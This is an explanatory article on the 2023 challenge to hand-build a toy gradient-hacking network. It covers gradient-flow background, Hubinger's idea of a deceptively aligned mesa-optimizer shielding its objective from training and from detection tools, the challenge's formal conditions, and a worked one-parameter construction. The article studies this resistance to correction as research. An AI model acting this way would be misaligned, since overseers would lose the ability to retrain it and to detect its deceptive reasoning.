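# The 2023 challenge to construct a toy gradient hacker, and the networks proposed in answer

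## What gradient hacking is and why people were asked to build an example

Gradient hacking is a hypothetical behaviour in which a machine-learning model influences how training changes it, usually to keep a goal of its own. The idea dates from 2019. On 9 March 2023, two AI safety researchers, Thomas Larsen and Thomas Kwa, asked readers of LessWrong and the Alignment Forum (two linked web forums where much AI safety research first appears) to build a very small neural network that does this, or to prove that no such network can exist. Understanding the answers requires some background on how networks learn, most of which can be explained using a network with a single adjustable number.

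### Training a network with one weight

A neural network is a formula with adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights, and θ stands for the whole list of them. Large models have billions. The smallest possible network has one weight, *w*, and multiplies its input by *w*. Suppose the training data consist of one example, with input 2 and correct answer 6. The right weight is 3, but training might start at *w* = 1.

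At that point the output is 2, so the residual, meaning the output minus the correct answer of 6, is −4. The loss is the average of the squared residuals over all examples, which here is 16. For any weight *w*, the loss is L(*w*) = (2*w* − 6)².

The gradient is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each parameter. Each slope measures how fast the loss rises when that parameter goes up a little and all the others stay where they are. With one weight there is one slope, 4(2*w* − 6), which equals −16 at the start. A negative slope means that raising *w* lowers the loss. Gradient descent moves every parameter against its slope, by the slope times a small step size. With a step size of 0.1, two updates go like this:

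| | *w* | Output | Residual | Loss | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 2 | −4 | 16 | −16 |
| After one update | 2.6 | 5.2 | −0.8 | 0.64 | −3.2 |
| After two updates | 2.92 | 5.84 | −0.16 | 0.0256 | −0.64 |

The updates shrink as the slope flattens, and *w* approaches 3. The procedure evaluates the loss only at the current value of *w*.

Mathematicians often prefer an idealised version of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, called gradient flow, in which *w* changes continuously. Larsen and Kwa's challenge assumes gradient flow on the whole dataset. This assumption matters because some protective tricks that work under gradient flow fail when the steps have a finite size.

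### Local and global minima

The loss above has a single valley, but most networks have a more complicated loss landscape. A simple example in one dimension is a loss curve over *w* with two valleys. From the far left, the curve falls to a valley floor at *w* = −1, where the loss is 1. It then climbs to a hilltop at *w* = 0, falls to a deeper floor at *w* = 2, where the loss is 0, and rises from there on.

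The floor at −1 is a strict local minimum, meaning its loss is lower than at every other nearby point. The floor at 2 is the global minimum, where the loss is lowest overall. Gradient flow that starts anywhere to the left of the hilltop ends at −1 and stays there, because the slope at the floor is zero and the procedure uses no information about the far side of the hill. The slope at the hilltop is also zero, so training that starts exactly there doesn't move, but the slightest nudge sends it down one side or the other. The hilltop therefore doesn't meet the challenge, which requires training to return to a point after being nudged away.

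Training can settle on weights that are not the best available without anything clever happening inside the network. It counts as gradient hacking only if the weights persist because of something the network itself computes.

### Hubinger's proposal

The idea of gradient hacking first appeared in a footnote to *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper studied trained models that are themselves optimizers, meaning they search for ways to achieve some objective. It called such a model a mesa-optimizer and its objective the mesa-objective, which may differ from the one its trainers intended. A mesa-optimizer is deceptively aligned if it behaves as the trainers want during training only because doing so serves its own objective. The footnote pointed out that such a model would have a reason to stop training from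 altering that objective, for example by making itself more brittle to changes in it.

Evan Hubinger expanded the footnote into a short post later that year, *Gradient hacking* (2019), which defines the term as a deceptively aligned mesa-optimizer purposefully acting "in ways which cause gradient descent to update it in a particular way". Hubinger worried about a case where developers have tools that can detect deceptive reasoning inside a model, but run them only once, after training, because they take so many resources. A model that knew this could steer its own updates until the same bad behaviour was hard-coded, with no deceptive reasoning left to find. Hubinger proposed running the tools throughout training, which would require tools that use few resources.

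A model has no access to its training code, but it could steer its own updates through its outputs, which determine the loss. Hubinger suggested that the model could check whether its objective is intact and fail badly if it isn't. Any change to the objective, with the other parameters held fixed, would then raise the loss, so gradient descent would not change the objective. Hubinger conceded that if the model ever actually failed, gradient descent would probably remove the check, so the mechanism depends on the model never reaching that point.

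The post has no worked example, but two weights are enough to write one down. Let *w* = 1 represent the objective that the check protects. The training task on its own would prefer *w* = 3, and contributes (*w* − 3)² to the loss. A second weight *c*, which cannot go below zero, sets the strength of the check, and the check adds a penalty that grows as *w* leaves 1:

L(*w*, *c*) = (*w* − 3)² + *c*(*w* − 1)²

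Suppose training starts at *w* = 1 and *c* = 9. The penalty has zero slope at *w* = 1, while the task contributes a slope of −4, so the objective *w* starts to move immediately. It pauses near *w* = 1.2, where the two slopes cancel. There the loss has a positive slope with respect to *c*, (*w* − 1)² = 0.04, so training starts to lower *c*. As *c* falls, *w* drifts further from 1, which increases this slope and makes *c* fall faster. With a step size of 0.01, the penalty is gone after roughly 8,300 steps. Without any penalty, *w* would have covered 99% of the distance to 3 in about 230 steps. Raising the initial *c* from 9 to 99 makes the penalty last about a thousand times as long, but it still disappears.

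That penalty was gentle, and Hubinger said "fail hard". A harsher one is *c*·|*w* − 1|, which has a sharp V at *w* = 1 instead of a rounded bottom. (Ordinary networks can produce kinks like this.) With *c* = 9, the total slope is about +5 just to the right of 1 and −13 just to the left, so training pushes *w* back from both sides. The slope with respect to *c* is |*w* − 1|, which is zero when *w* = 1. The protection therefore does hold under gradient flow, since after a small disturbance *w* returns to 1 and *c* stops changing.

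This protection fails when training takes finite steps. The steps carry *w* back and forth across the bottom of the V, and *c* shrinks a little whenever *w* is off the bottom. At a step size of 0.01, *c* drops below 4 after about 11,000 steps, and from then on the check is too weak to hold *w* in place. Halving the step size roughly quadruples the number of steps this takes. Even under gradient flow, *c* doesn't return to its value before the disturbance, since it can settle at any value above 4, but the challenge requires every parameter to return, including those that make up the protective mechanism.

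### Why a hand-built example would matter

By early 2023 there was serious doubt about whether gradient hacking was possible. *Gradient hacking is extremely difficult* (2023), a post from the AI safety company Conjecture, appeared about six weeks before the challenge. It describes spending a while trying to construct toy gradient hackers by hand and failing, though it acknowledges that this might reflect a lack of creativity rather than the difficulty of the problem.

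The post's argument starts from the fact that gradient descent adjusts every part of a network at once. Suppose one part, H, makes another part, X, give wrong answers. The same update changes the inside of H, the inputs H relies on, the connections from H to X, X's sensitivity to H, and X's influence on the output, each in proportion to its effect on the loss. This happens without any separate step to identify H as the cause. H also can't protect itself by making the network fail catastrophically after a somewhat larger change. The current slope of the loss doesn't reflect that failure, so gradient descent makes the change anyway and then repairs the damage. Conjecture concluded that under ideal gradient descent, with training examples that the model cannot influence, a gradient hacker probably couldn't form or last for long.

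The V-shaped check is some evidence against the broadest reading of this argument, because the weight sits exactly at the edge and the slopes on both sides reflect it. But a two-weight formula is much simpler than a network that computes its own gradient and acts on it. The post also notes that a gradient hacker is simple to construct if the designer shields its circuitry from gradient descent. It is still unclear whether one can survive when training can alter every part of it.

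A single working example would show that gradient hacking is possible in principle. A designer can set the weights of a small network directly, without training, and then check whether training restores them after a disturbance. If it does, any argument that rules out gradient hacking altogether must contain a mistake or an assumption that the example violates. The example would provide almost no evidence about how likely gradient hacking is in practice, because weights that a person chose with care might lie in a tiny region that training from an ordinary random start would never reach. Hubinger's scenario also requires a model that understands its situation and has a reason to protect itself, and no network small enough to build by hand has either.

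A proof that gradient hacking is impossible would also be informative, but only about settings that meet its assumptions. A theorem about gradient flow on a fixed dataset would not settle whether gradient hacking can occur with finite steps, or in reinforcement learning, where a model's actions affect the data it later learns from.

### The challenge of March 2023

In *Challenge*, Larsen and Kwa (2023) posed a "relatively clean subproblem" that they had found a few months earlier while thinking about gradient hacking. They asked for a network that takes its own weights as input and computes its own gradient. Training from any nearby starting point must always return the weights to a chosen setting that is not the best one available. If no one could build such a network, they asked for a proof that none exists under the stated conditions.

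The definition does not involve deception, a mesa-objective or knowledge of the outside world. The chosen weights stand in for the goal, and the internal copy of the gradient for the model's understanding of its own training. Larsen and Kwa wrote that this captured an intuition about gradient hackers, which is that such a network has a target and must then work out what to output so that the gradient moves it there.

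The post drew only ten comments, four of them from Larsen and one of them since deleted. The highest-scoring reply came from John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who had already worked with Larsen through MATS, a training programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety with established researchers. According to the MATS profile *Thomas Larsen*, Larsen was in Wentworth's group in the summer of 2022 and in Nate Soares's the following winter, then continued that work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit.

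Kwa was already at MIRI. In the retrospective dialogue *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023), Kwa recalled that the team began in September 2022 with Vivek Hebbar, Peter Barnett and Kwa, and that Larsen and James Lucassen joined around January. Soares mentored them loosely, for about one week in six. The project aimed to characterise the "sharp left turn", a scenario where an AI's abilities suddenly extend to new situations but its good behaviour does not, and it drifted towards the general theory of goal-directed thinking. Kwa was disappointed with the results and thought the project had produced too few concrete problems to work on.

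The main dialogue in *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* doesn't mention gradient hacking, so it cannot show how the challenge fitted into the team's work. In the comments, a reply about getting feedback without giving away sensitive research mentions writing an Alignment Forum post for less dangerous ideas "like we did once". The *Challenge* page lists a comment on the retrospective, dated 3 October 2023, among the places that link to it. Quite possibly these are the same comment, in which case the challenge was the team's one experiment in putting a problem before the public, but that is a guess from little evidence.

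The *Challenge* appears to be the only formal invitation to build a gradient hacker. Forum commenters have also asked informally whether anyone had a toy example, or whether the mechanisms described in a post would survive in an actual small network. Interest has continued, and two posts from March 2026 link to the *Challenge*.

A reader who knows the exact conditions of the challenge and why the existing proposals fail can judge whether a new candidate network meets the challenge or exploits a gap in the wording. They can also judge how much we would learn about ordinarily trained models from a success or a proof of impossibility.

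## What the challenge's conditions require of a network

The designer of a submission chooses a network architecture *f*, a target setting θ_g for its parameters, and a dataset *D* to train it on. Larsen and Kwa call the combination a gradient hacker if it meets three conditions, numbered 1, 2a and 2b. Their wording is stricter than the informal idea of a gradient hacker in some places and much looser in others.

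### The formal statement

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *x* | The data input, a list of *d* numbers |
| θ | The trainable parameters, a list of *p* numbers (the original post writes *w* for this count) |
| *f*(*x*, θ) | The network's output, a single number |
| *D* | The dataset: *n* inputs *x*ᵢ with their correct answers *y*ᵢ |
| L(θ) | The loss, (1/*n*) Σᵢ (*f*(*x*ᵢ, θ) − *y*ᵢ)² |
| ∇L(θ) | The gradient, a list of *p* slopes |
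| θ(*t*) | The parameters at time *t* of training; under gradient flow their velocity is −∇L(θ(*t*)) |
| ‖θ₀ − θ_g‖ | The distance from a starting point θ₀ to the target |

The network has to be feedforward, meaning that values pass from input to output without looping back, and it has to take its *p* trainable parameters, θ, as input along with the *d* data values in *x*. These inputs need at least *p* + *d* connections, each with a weight, but there are only *p* parameters to set those weights. Some parameters therefore have to set several weights at once, which is called weight sharing and which Larsen and Kwa allow. The shortage of parameters is severe in a fully connected first layer, which has 110 connections if there are ten parameters, one data value and ten hidden units.

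θ is both the network's weights and part of its input, so changing θ affects the output in two ways, and ∇L includes both effects. For example, if a one-weight network multiplies its input by *w*, and its input is *w* itself, the output is *w*², which has a slope of 2*w*. A training program that treated the input copy of *w* as fixed data would use a slope of *w* instead. Anyone testing a submission needs the full slope, because otherwise training doesn't follow the gradient of L.

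The conditions are as follows.

- **Condition 1.** Some θ has L(θ) < L(θ_g), so the target is not a global minimum.
- **Condition 2.** There is a distance ε > 0 such that both of these hold for every start θ₀ with ‖θ₀ − θ_g‖ < ε:
  - **2a.** Training converges to the target: θ(*t*) approaches θ_g as *t* grows without limit.
  - **2b.** Some subset of the network's activations, averaged over the examples in *D*, equals ∇L(θ₀).

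The starting points within distance ε of the target form a ball, which the designer can make as small as they like. Conditions 1 and 2a alone describe an ordinary bad local minimum, such as the shallower of two valleys in a loss curve. Only condition 2b and the rule about reading θ introduce anything resembling self-knowledge.

### Why the target must be a strict local minimum

Under gradient flow, the loss changes at a rate of −‖∇L‖², minus the squared length of the gradient. Rauch derives this in one line from the chain rule in the lecture notes *Gradient Systems*. The rate is never positive, so the loss never rises during training.

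By 2a, training from any point θ₀ ≠ θ_g in the ball ends at θ_g. The loss cannot rise along the way, so L(θ_g) ≤ L(θ₀). If the two losses were equal, the loss would be constant along the whole path, so the gradient at θ₀ would be zero. Training would then never leave θ₀, which contradicts 2a. The loss at θ_g is therefore strictly lower than at every other point in the ball.

The converse is almost true, but Rauch gives a counterexample, the function |*X*|²⁸(1 + sin²(1/|*X*|)/10), where |*X*| is the distance from the origin. The origin is a strict local minimum, but around it are infinitely many circles on which the gradient is zero, with radii that shrink to zero, like level ledges cut into the sides of a bowl all the way down. Every ball around the origin, however small, therefore contains starting points that lie on one of these circles and stay there.

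The converse holds if ledges are excluded. *On the stable equilibrium points of gradient systems* (Absil and Kurdyka, 2006) shows that for any loss with a continuous gradient, the flow is stable at a point and returns there from all nearby starts exactly when the point is a local minimum and no other zero-gradient point lies close by. If the loss is also analytic, meaning that it matches its Taylor series around every point, ledges of this kind cannot occur, and a strict local minimum is enough for the flow to be stable and return. Networks built from smooth functions such as tanh have analytic losses.

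The usual test for 2a uses the eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, at θ_g. If all the eigenvalues are positive, the loss curves upward in every direction and 2a holds. If any is negative, 2a fails. If the smallest is zero, the test is inconclusive, as Absil and Kurdyka point out with the function *x*⁴, which has no curvature at 0 although gradient flow converges to 0 from every starting point. Gradient flow takes about 1,240 units of time to go from 0.1 to 0.01 on *x*⁴, compared with about 1.15 on *x*², so a short simulation could make a valid target look like a failure.

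Condition 2a requires the gradient to be zero at θ_g, and condition 1 requires a better setting to exist, so the loss at θ_g is above zero and the network gets at least one example wrong. With a single training example, the output must be at a peak below the correct answer or at a trough above it, so that any small change to the parameters makes the answer worse. With several examples, the errors can balance. Suppose the network has a single parameter θ and its output near the target is θ·*x*, and that two examples have inputs 1 and −1 and the same correct answer, 1. Raising θ reduces the error on one example and increases it on the other. The loss is 1 + θ², which has a strict local minimum at θ = 0. To meet condition 1, the designer would still have to add something to the network that brings the loss below 1 at a more distant value of θ.

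### No idle parameters, and no flat curves

If small changes to a parameter don't affect the loss, the slope for that parameter is zero, so if it is nudged from 0.5 to 0.51, training leaves it at 0.51. A single such parameter therefore violates condition 2a, however firmly training holds the others in place. The commenter abhayesian raised this objection to the first answer in the challenge's thread.

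A network with no idle parameter can fail in the same way if several parameters can change together without affecting the loss. This happens in networks of ReLU units, the most common kind. A ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so multiplying its input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. For example, a network with one such unit, *w*₂·relu(*w*₁·*x*), outputs 6*x* for positive *x* when *w*₁ = 2 and *w*₂ = 3. Multiplying *w*₁ by 1.01 and dividing *w*₂ by 1.01 leaves the output unchanged. Any smaller increase works too, so equally good settings lie arbitrarily close to the target. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) uses this rescaling to show that a minimum of such a network belongs to an infinite family of settings with identical behaviour.

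Gradient flow also preserves *w*₁² − *w*₂², because the two squares change at the same rate. At (2, 3) the difference is −5. If a nudge moves the weights to (2.1, 3), the difference becomes −4.59 and stays there, so training that restores the product to 6 ends near (2.032, 2.953). Vardi and Shamir (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in ReLU Networks with the Square Loss*, study this one-unit network under gradient flow with squared-error loss and use the same conserved quantity. *Conservation Law Breaking at the Edge of Stability* (2026) gives a short proof that in ReLU networks of any depth without bias terms, the sums of squared weights in two neighbouring layers change at equal rates, because rescaling the two layers leaves the loss unchanged. A standard network of this type therefore cannot satisfy 2a at any setting of its weights.

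Other flat directions are easier to overlook. If no training example comes close to activating a ReLU unit, small changes to the weights into and out of it don't affect the network's output on the training data. If two hidden units, whether ReLU or tanh, have identical incoming weights, the designer can move some outgoing weight from one to the other without changing the output. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, a survey by Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), distinguishes continuous symmetries, such as rescaling, from discrete ones, such as swapping two hidden units or flipping the signs of a tanh unit's incoming and outgoing weights. Discrete symmetries generally create separate copies of a minimum, which 2a permits.

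Weight sharing can remove the rescaling symmetry. If one parameter *w* is used for both weights, the output for positive *x* and *w* is *w*²*x*, and there is no second weight to compensate for a change in the first. Feeding the parameters back in as inputs can also remove the symmetry, but only in some arrangements. If the hidden unit receives *w*₁ through a hard-coded weight of 1, the output is *w*₂·relu(*w*₁·*x* + *w*₁), and doubling *w*₁ while halving *w*₂ still leaves it unchanged. If the unit instead receives *w*₁ through a weight that is itself *w*₁, the output becomes *w*₂·relu(*w*₁·*x* + *w*₁²), which no longer has the symmetry. Changing (*w*₁, *w*₂) from (1, 3) to (2, 1.5) changes the outputs for inputs 1 and 2 from 6 and 9 to 9 and 12.

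Hard-coding some of the weights is another option. In *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof*, Lim, Putterman and colleagues (2024) built networks that fix certain weights in each layer during training. They proved that suitable patterns of fixed weights remove the symmetries that come from swapping hidden units. They believe, but did not prove, that the fixed weights also remove the rescaling symmetry, because they set a scale for the other weights. They proved that a different design, which replaces ReLU with a function that mixes the hidden units, removes both kinds of symmetry. They were studying trained networks in general, and removing symmetries does not by itself produce a strict minimum. Regularisation that penalises large weights would also break the rescaling symmetry, but the challenge's loss is plain squared error.

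### What it means to compute the gradient

The gradient has one slope per parameter, so 2b requires *p* activations, each with a dataset average equal to the matching slope. This must hold at every starting point in the ball. All the slopes are zero at θ_g, so *p* units that always output zero would satisfy 2b there, but nowhere else in the ball.

A single ReLU unit cannot represent a slope throughout the ball, because its activation is never negative. Every slope is negative somewhere in the ball, since the loss falls as a parameter rises towards its target value from below. A pair of ReLU units could carry the positive and negative parts of a slope, but condition 2b as written doesn't allow this. In a footnote, Larsen and Kwa concede that the condition is "a bit strict" and explain that they did not want to list everything that might count as equivalent to the gradient. The simplest solution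 is to use linear units, which can output negative numbers.

The equality also rules out kinks. A V-shaped penalty such as *c*·|*w* − 1| can hold *w* at 1 under gradient flow, but it has no gradient at the tip of the V, and 2b applies there because the ball includes the target. If the network's activations vary continuously with θ, as they do in ordinary networks, 2b makes the gradient continuous throughout the ball, which is the smoothness that Absil and Kurdyka's result requires. A ReLU network can still qualify if its kinks don't disturb the gradient near the target.

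The calculation must also stay correct when its own weights change slightly. Suppose a unit produces the right slope by multiplying some quantity by a trainable weight *c* = 1. Changing *c* to 1.01 makes its answer 1% too large, unless the true slope also changes by 1%. The designer could try to make the errors cancel, since the network can read *c*, or could hard-code the weights in the calculation. The original statement of the challenge does not forbid hard-coding, although Larsen later narrowed the kinds of network that count.

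In another respect 2b requires very little, because the gradient activations don't have to affect anything or help return the weights to the target. In the example with loss 1 + θ², the gradient is 2θ, and a linear unit that reads θ through a hard-coded weight of 2 computes this exactly on every example. Here the balance between the two errors returns the weights to the target, so deleting the unit would make no difference to training. The largest gap between the formal definition and the idea behind it is that 2b allows such a unit. The idea was that the network would use the gradient it computed to determine its output.

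### A weaker aim: keeping some weights constant

Some discussions of gradient hacking consider a weaker condition than returning to a target. *Extremely naive gradient hacking doesn't work*, a post by the forum user ojorgensen, considers only whether a model can keep the parameter encoding its objective unchanged through one step of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights using a single example or a small batch. The post points out that this requires the slope of the loss with respect to that parameter to be exactly zero. It examines a strategy proposed by Hubinger, in which the model checks its objective and fails badly if the objective has changed. Hubinger told ojorgensen by email in November 2022 that he no longer endorsed that example.

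An idle parameter achieves this weaker aim perfectly because its slope is always zero, but it fails 2a, which requires training to move a displaced parameter back. Balanced errors satisfy 2a but not the weaker aim. For example, with loss 1 + θ² at θ = 0, the two examples contribute slopes of −2 and 2, which cancel on average, but an SGD step that uses only one of them moves θ.

The post also argues that a small change to a parameter cannot make the loss worse in both directions, which is true wherever the slope is not zero but false at a strict minimum. For example, (*w* − 1)² is 0 at *w* = 1 and 0.0001 at both 0.99 and 1.01. Because the post assumes the loss is differentiable, its argument does rule out V-shaped penalties, but not smooth ones with a strict minimum. A rounded penalty fails because the training task's own loss has a slope at the protected value.

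Random regularisation is a possible defence against a network that would otherwise keep its weights constant. Suppose training adds a penalty λ*w*² to the loss and draws a new λ at random for each step. The penalty's slope at *w* = 1 is 0.2 when λ is 0.1 and 0.6 when λ is 0.3. The slope from the network's own errors would have to be −0.2 in the first case and −0.6 in the second to keep *w* still. A deterministic network has no way to predict λ, so it cannot cancel the penalty's slope at each step, and *w* moves.

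The argument works against a network that holds a weight exactly constant, unless that weight is zero, where this penalty has no slope. It is much weaker against a network that pulls its weights back. If the network's errors contribute 10(*w* − 1)² to the loss, the total loss is lowest at *w* = 0.990 when λ is 0.1 and at *w* = 0.971 when λ is 0.3, so the weight moves between these values but stays close to 1. The protection that randomness offers therefore depends on how steeply the loss from the network's errors rises compared with the penalty. None of this affects a submission to the challenge, because the challenge's loss has no penalty term.

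### Two objections to the conditions

Stephen Fowler, another commenter on the challenge, suspected that two of its restrictions were too strong, and that a proof either way would exploit them and show little about real gradient hackers.

Fowler's first objection was to the network reading all its weights. A realistic model might pick up clues about its parameters, perhaps a brief summary inferred from its own behaviour, but not a complete list. This is a fair criticism of the challenge's realism. A network that succeeds with a full copy of its weights leaves open whether clues would be enough. An impossibility proof might not cover partial knowledge either. Having less information should not help a network, but the full copy is possible only with weight sharing, which restricts what the network can compute. A proof that relied on that restriction would not apply to a model with billions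 of independent weights and no copy of them.

The other objection was to requiring training to return to a single point, θ_g. Fowler thought it more appropriate for training to return to any parameter setting that produces the same behaviour as θ_g. The rescaling example supports this. After the nudge to (2.1, 3), training ended near (2.032, 2.953), which restores the original behaviour completely but still fails 2a. EleutherAI's *Towards Deconfusing Gradient Hacking* considers a similar constraint, that a model's objective must give the same value to models that behave the same on all inputs. Zhao and colleagues describe a standard way to make such a change precise, which is to treat each family of equivalent settings as a single point.

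This version is easier for the builder, though Fowler expected it to be harder. Any network that returns to θ_g also returns to the set containing it. This version would also permit rescaling and idle weights in parts of the network that don't affect the output. Judging a submission could be harder, because it is not always obvious which settings are equivalent. Zhao and colleagues note that some ReLU networks compute the same function even though no combination of rescaling and swapping turns one into the other.

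Fowler also wondered whether a gradient hacker would preserve only some of its capabilities and let the rest of its behaviour change. The V-shaped penalty is a small example, since under gradient flow it restores *w* but not its own strength. A definition based on what survives, rather than on where every parameter ends up, would be closer to Hubinger's original concern. However, it would require deciding which features count, which is unnecessary with a single target point.

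### Harder versions, and how to check a submission

Larsen and Kwa listed more ambitious problems in case gradient hackers exist. One is to characterise all of them, or at least to find a property they must share. Another is to build them for arbitrarily large datasets, inputs, parameter counts and depths. They also proposed two variations on 2b. In one, the activations equal the full gradient on every input, rather than only on average. In the other, the activations on each input correspond to the gradient for that input alone. That gradient depends on the error, so this variation requires information about the correct answer. An exact solution to either would satisfy the original 2b, because the full gradient is the average of the per-example gradients.

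These steps would expose most faulty submissions to the original challenge:

1. List every trainable parameter and every hard-coded weight, and confirm that the network reads all the trainable ones.
2. Find a specific θ with a lower loss than θ_g.
3. Confirm that the gradient at θ_g is zero, counting the effect of θ both as weights and as input.
4. Compute the eigenvalues of the Hessian at θ_g. If any are zero, look along those directions for idle parameters, rescaling and duplicate units.
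5. Nudge each parameter separately, then many at once, and train with very small steps until the weights return or clearly settle elsewhere.
6. Compare the gradient activations with the true gradient at several nudged settings, including nudges to any trainable weights that the calculation uses.
7. Disconnect the gradient activations from the output and repeat step 5. If the weights still return to θ_g, the submission may meet the written conditions, but its self-knowledge is not what protects the target.

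## The first proposal: a poor local minimum with a gradient calculator attached

John Wentworth replied to Larsen and Kwa with a two-step recipe. The designer first chooses a network and dataset that have a local minimum that is not a global minimum, and uses that minimum as the target. The designer then adds a layer that estimates the gradient and "doesn't connect to the output at all". The local minimum meets conditions 1 and 2a, and the extra layer meets 2b. Wentworth presented this only as the easiest way to satisfy the definition and gave no example. Whether it works depends on the details, and the first attempt to supply them ran into problems in the same thread.

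### Finding a suitable local minimum

Even a network with one ReLU unit and one weight can have poor local minima that meet 2a. *On the Quality of the Initial Basin in Overspecified Neural Networks* (Safran and Shamir, 2015) describes a family of two-example datasets for such a network, whose output is relu(*w*·*x*). In one of them, the correct answer is ½ for the input ½ and 1 for the input −1. No weight gets both right. If *w* is positive, the unit outputs zero for the input −1, and the loss is lowest at *w* = 1, which fits the other example and leaves a loss of ½. If *w* is negative, the unit outputs zero for the input ½, and *w* = −1 fits the other example, leaving a loss of only ⅛.

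For positive *w* the loss is ½ + (*w* − 1)²/8, so training from any positive start ends at *w* = 1, even though *w* = −1 gives a lower loss. The example with input −1 has the same error for every positive *w*, so it contributes no slope. The slope of the whole loss is (*w* − 1)/4, and a single linear unit that takes *w* as input and outputs *w*/4 − ¼ would compute it exactly. With that unit attached, the network meets all three conditions.

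Safran and Shamir extend the construction to *d* weights by giving each weight its own input coordinate and its own pair of examples, so each weight settles independently at its good or its poor value. The loss then has 2ᵈ strict local minima. If the designer picks the one where every weight is 1, the slope for each weight is (*w* − 1)/(4*d*), and *d* linear units can compute the full gradient. This goes a long way towards meeting the more ambitious version of the challenge, which asks for gradient hackers with arbitrarily many parameters and examples. If each weight is randomly initialized with equal chances of being positive or negative, training reaches this minimum with probability 1 in 2ᵈ, or about one in a thousand for ten weights. Most other starts lead to a mixture of good and poor values.

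Poor local minima are also common in more ordinary networks, but those usually fail 2a. *Small nonlinearities in activation functions create bad local minima in neural networks* (2018) proves that a ReLU network with one hidden layer has a local minimum worse than the global one whenever a linear model cannot fit the data perfectly. Rescaling connects this minimum to infinitely many equivalent ones, which violates 2a.

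Adding more units can also make a strict minimum flat. Zimmermann, Grillo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing spurious minima for planar features by skip connections*, study networks that learn to imitate a fixed network of three ReLU units. They prove that a poor local minimum exists whenever the learning network has at least three units. The minimum is strict with exactly three units but flat with more, because the network can then split one unit into several copies that share its output weight in any proportion. Even the three-unit result depends on describing the network by each unit's direction and strength, since the rescaling problem remains in the raw weights. A designer could avoid that problem by training the directions and strengths directly and computing the weights from them.

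### The calculator's own weights

The objection abhayesian raised about idle parameters concerned the second step of the recipe. If the calculator doesn't influence the output, its weights can change "with no consequence to the loss", so the network fails 2a if they are trainable. Nudging one of them could also make the network fail 2b, because training would never correct the resulting error in the calculator.

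Wentworth agreed and suggested hard-coding the calculator's weights, which the original challenge allows. A hard-coded weight is not part of θ, so training doesn't have to restore it and the gradient has no component for it.

Wentworth's layer also only "estimates" the gradient, while condition 2b requires equality at every point of a ball around the target. This is easy in the one-weight network because the slope is a linear function of the weight. But in a deeper network, the parameters multiply one another and the slopes contain terms such as *w*³.

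Weight sharing lets a network compute such terms exactly. If a linear unit receives *w* through a connection whose weight is also *w*, it outputs *w*². Passing that value through another connection with weight *w* gives *w*³. These weights are copies of a parameter that the rest of the network uses, so training restores them when it restores the original.

This method works for any strict local minimum of a network made of linear and ReLU units, with weights that are either fixed or copied from θ, as long as no ReLU unit has an input of exactly zero at that target for any training example. The same units then stay on throughout a small ball around the target, so the output and every slope of the loss are polynomials in the parameters. A calculator can add up the terms, although a large network would have an enormous number of them. Tanh networks are harder because their slopes generally involve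 products of activations, which ordinary layers can only approximate. An approximation would match Wentworth's description but fail 2b.

The calculator also depends on the correct answers, since the loss does. The dataset here is fixed, so the designer can build the answers into the hard-coded weights. This dependence was a serious difficulty in *Self-Gradient Networks* (Aboutalebi, Shafiee and Wong, 2020), which presents image classifiers that use their own gradient. The classifiers were meant to resist adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an image that cause a network to misclassify it. Their gradient has a slope for each part of the input image rather than for each weight.

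Aboutalebi and colleagues first gave a classifier the true gradient as an extra input. Its accuracy on attacked images was 82.4%, compared with 45.1% for a classifier without the gradient. But the true gradient depends on the correct label, which is unavailable when the classifier is in use. They therefore replaced the loss with the sum of the network's scores for all the classes, and fed the gradient of that sum into a second pass through the network. Feeding a gradient back into a network also changes the gradient, which they had to take into account. Wentworth's calculator avoids this problem because the rest of the network doesn't use its result.

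### A complete network with one parameter

Safran and Shamir's one-unit network cannot fit both of its examples, so even its best weight leaves an error. In a slightly larger network, training can hold a parameter at a poor setting even though another setting gets every answer right.

The dataset again has two examples. The input *x* = 1 has the correct answer 1, and *x* = −1 has the correct answer −1. The network has one trainable parameter, θ, and its output is

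*f*(*x*, θ) = θ − relu(θ + 2*x* − 3) − 2·relu(θ − 2*x* − 3)

Written as a feedforward network, this has three inputs (*x*, a constant 1, and θ) and one hidden layer with four units. The parameter θ is both an input and the weight on the constant input, and the designer hard-codes every other weight.

| Unit | Inputs and their weights | Fixed offset | Value | Weight to the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
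| A (linear) | constant 1, weight θ | 0 | θ | 1 |
| P (ReLU) | constant 1, weight θ; *x*, weight 2 | −3 | relu(θ + 2*x* − 3) | −1 |
| Q (ReLU) | constant 1, weight θ; *x*, weight −2 | −3 | relu(θ − 2*x* − 3) | −2 |
| G (linear) | θ, weight 2 | 0 | 2θ | 0 |

G is the gradient calculator. It is the only unit that reads the input copy of θ, and its weight to the output is zero.

When θ is below 1, P and Q output zero on both examples, so the network outputs θ for both. The correct answers are 1 and −1, so the loss is ½[(θ − 1)² + (θ + 1)²] = 1 + θ². In this range, the loss is lowest at θ = 0, which is the target.

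When θ is between 1 and 5, P is on for *x* = 1 and Q is on for *x* = −1. P cancels any further rise in θ, so the output for *x* = 1 stays at the correct value of 1. The output for *x* = −1 is θ − 2(θ − 1) = 2 − θ, which reaches the correct value of −1 at θ = 3. The loss in this range is (θ − 3)²/2.

| θ | Output for *x* = 1 | Output for *x* = −1 | Loss | Slope of the loss | Value of G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
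| −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1.25 | −1 | −1 |
| 0 (target) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.81 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 1.1 | 1 | 0.9 | 1.805 | −1.9 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | −1 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

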